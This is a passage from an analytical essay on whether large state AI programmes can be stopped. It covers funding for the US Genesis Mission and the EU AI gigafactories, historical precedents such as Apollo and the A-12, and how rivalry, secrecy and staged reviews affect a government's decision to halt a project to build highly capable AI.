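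By late November 2026, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies had committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. The mission's director, Darío Gil, called it "a decade-long endeavor". But both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft proposed capping Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million. Congress had not passed a budget for the year, and temporary funding was due to expire on 11 December.

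Some of the $5 billion may be money that agencies would have spent on research anyway. According to Zhang, Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. If agencies have moved existing money, the programme will be harder to measure and to cut, because no separate budget line will cover all of it.

Nobody has published a total cost for the Genesis Mission. In FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*, from April 2026, the Energy Department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, says it has been hard to define how much the programme needs and that later years are "what we really need to solidify". Without an estimate, officials can ask for more each year and never report an overrun, whereas even a low-balled estimate would let critics show that costs had risen.

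Most of the research awards are easy to end, because the government could let them expire and owe nothing further. Small teams get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, while large teams get three to five times as much for three years, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 297 projects in the first year's awards. If they share the $293 million first announced, the average award will be about $1 million.

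The order sets no end date, and its formal reviews are not designed to stop the programme. The energy secretary must report to the president every year, starting by 24 November 2026. The report must cover the computing platform, users, research results, partnerships and further needs, but it does not have to judge whether the programme should continue. The secretary must also update the list of scientific challenges each year, which could end individual lines of work. The only regular chance for someone outside the programme to stop it is therefore the annual vote on funding, which is how Congress stopped the Super Collider.

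### The European Union's AI gigafactories

The European Commission wants companies to build up to seven very large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. It opened the competition in July 2026 with up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU and the rest from national governments, and hopes for at least €20 billion of private investment. Public bodies will mainly buy computing time from the finished centres. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives these limits on the EU's contribution:

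| Type of project | Maximum number | Phase one, each | Phase two, each | Total for all projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4 | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Large | 3 | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |

Phase one adds up to €1 billion for all seven projects and phase two to €4 billion. The phase one total matches Stan's (2026) estimate, in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, that only about €1 billion is committed. Most of the public money will come from the EU budget that starts in 2028, according to *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) by Mittelstand Cafe, a German business site that relays the official announcement.

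The gap between the phases could be a natural point to stop, since 80% of the EU's money would still be unspent, but that will depend on the contracts. If the EU promises to pay for phase two as long as the builders meet their targets, it will owe the money even if demand for the centres disappears. If it remains free not to fund phase two, private investors will bear more risk and may demand better terms or stay away.

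Investors and governments have been slow to commit to the EU's AI gigafactories. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the European Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to unnamed sources in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The lack of bids may not mean low interest, because bidders often wait until the last few days. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for large projects has since moved again, to 30 December. Medium projects have until 4 February 2027. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes Deutsche Telekom as wary of the economics.

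Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that member states had asked for more time to arrange their own funding for the planned AI gigafactories. DN's *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* also reports her saying that an earlier call for interest had produced 77 proposals, when the Commission expected four or five. Each proposal now has local supporters who would object if the Commission dropped the scheme. But dropping it would cost very little now because no contracts have been awarded. The Commission plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants construction to start that year, so cancelling will soon become more expensive.

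### A state project to build highly capable AI

Neither Genesis nor the gigafactories is a single state project to build the most capable AI possible. If a government started one, foreign rivalry would probably be the strongest pressure to continue, because under the continuation rule it raises the value that officials place on finishing. Suppose the project needs another $100 billion and its results will be worth $60 billion. On those figures alone, the government should stop. But officials might believe that stopping would increase a rival's chance of gaining a decisive lead, and that such a lead would cost the country $1 trillion. The government should still stop if that chance rises by three percentage points, but it should finish if the chance rises by five. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within two points, so people who want to continue can nearly always find a figure that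 supports them.

The same calculation should include the danger from the project. If the project has a 5% chance of causing a disaster costing $1 trillion, the two risks cancel out, and the government should stop. Officials who count only the risk from the rival will continue when they should not.

History suggests that rivalry makes a national programme harder to stop, but doesn't always protect it. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat ended because Japan remained an enemy and the Soviet Union was becoming a rival. The United States cancelled some Apollo missions once it had clearly won the race to the Moon. Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed other governments, and the American defence department started a large AI programme in 1983 partly in response. Officials cut that programme's AI research before the end of the decade, when the results were disappointing and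 the Japanese threat looked smaller. In the current case of Genesis, Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reports Gil's warnings that America can't afford to fall behind China, yet Congress rejected the Energy Department's main request. Members may not have believed that this particular money would affect the race.

Secrecy would probably make the project harder to stop, because fewer people would be in a position to object. Opponents can't vote against a project hidden in a general army fund. Secrecy also helps managers conceal bad news from their superiors. In 1990 officials assured the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, that a secret naval attack aircraft, the A-12, was on course. Within weeks the contractors admitted that they would overrun. Cheney cancelled it in January 1991, which shows that a minister can end a secret project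 once he learns the truth. The legal dispute with the contractors lasted until 2014. Secrecy might also make a project easier to stop, because a government that has never announced it can end it without public embarrassment. There is little evidence on how often this happens, since successful examples may still be secret.

Spreading jobs across many places would also make a national AI programme harder to stop, though perhaps by less than it does for weapons programmes. The Super Collider and the Edinburgh machine had few defenders, partly because most of the construction was in one place. Applications for Genesis money came from all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), and researchers who win grants may lobby to keep them. But a project to build highly capable AI would spend most of its money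 on chips and electricity. A data centre employs many people during construction but far fewer afterwards, and a country that imports its chips creates many of the jobs abroad. The evidence that local contracts sway votes in Congress is also mixed.

Dividing a national AI programme into stages should make it easier to stop, provided that each stage needs a fresh decision and produces something useful by itself. NASA could cancel Apollo 18 without wasting Apollo 17, whereas the middle section of California's railway would be much less useful without the rest. AI models fall between the two. Researchers can use one model without building the next, but a government that thinks it is in a race will see little value in a model that its rival has already surpassed.

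Staged reviews are also better at stopping projects that fail than projects that become dangerous. Reviewers who judge a project by whether its latest model met its targets will stop a disappointing project and approve a successful one. But if the worry is that the model has become too capable to control, strong results are a warning sign. The government would need a separate rule to halt work when a model reaches a certain level of capability or behaves in certain ways, and someone outside the project would have to enforce it.

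Reusable assets make it easier to end a project but harder to end the underlying work. A government that cancelled an AI project could move its chips to weather forecasting or medical research and avoid a large write-off. Edinburgh's computer room remained useful after ministers shelved the exascale machine, and NASA found a use for one of Apollo's spare rockets. But a government that still had its chips could also restart the AI project quickly. Trained models are even easier to keep, since storing one costs almost nothing. The United States built the Manhattan Project to beat Germany, but the project's laboratories and plants went on to make nuclear weapons for decades after the war. When Trump launched Genesis, he credited the wartime project as a basis for the Department of Energy and its laboratories, which now run the new programme.

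### One state programme or several firms

If rivalry works this way, it probably outweighs sunk cost in any state project that officials regard as vital to national security. In the field studies, past spending has a modest effect on whether people continue, whereas a belief that a rival might gain a decisive advantage can justify almost any remaining cost. Ministers would also feel this pressure before they had spent anything, and a new government would inherit it. Better intelligence about the rival, or an agreement that each side could check, would therefore do more to make such a project easier to stop than reminding officials to ignore sunk costs. The weakness in this argument is that officials who want to protect their careers have every reason to describe their motives as strategic, because citing a foreign rival sounds much more respectable than citing money already spent.

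Some people who worry about dangerous AI see an advantage in a single state programme, because one person could order it to stop, while several competing firms would all have to agree. If each of four firms had an 80% chance of agreeing to a pause, and they decided independently, the chance that all four would agree is 41%. In reality, each firm's decision would depend on the others'. A firm might be more willing to pause if its competitors did, or it might refuse because their pause would let it take the lead.

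However, firms face pressures that a state programme can escape. OpenAI paused Stargate UK over energy costs and regulation, and lenders have refused to fund other builders. A government can keep funding a state project for as long as it wants. Concentrating the work in one programme would remove only domestic competition. Foreign governments might treat the programme as a military threat and accelerate their own projects, which would strengthen the case for continuing.

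The comparison also leaves out a government's power to stop private firms by law. Unlike ministers who regulate private companies, ministers who run a national programme have approved its budget and promised voters that it will succeed, so they would be judging their own decision. A state programme is probably easier to halt than a private one if its leader wants to halt it, and harder if the leader does not. That makes Byrnes's 1945 proposal for an independent review more valuable for a state programme. The reviewers would need full access to the secret work and no past or future stake in it, and they would need to report directly to the person who could stop it.
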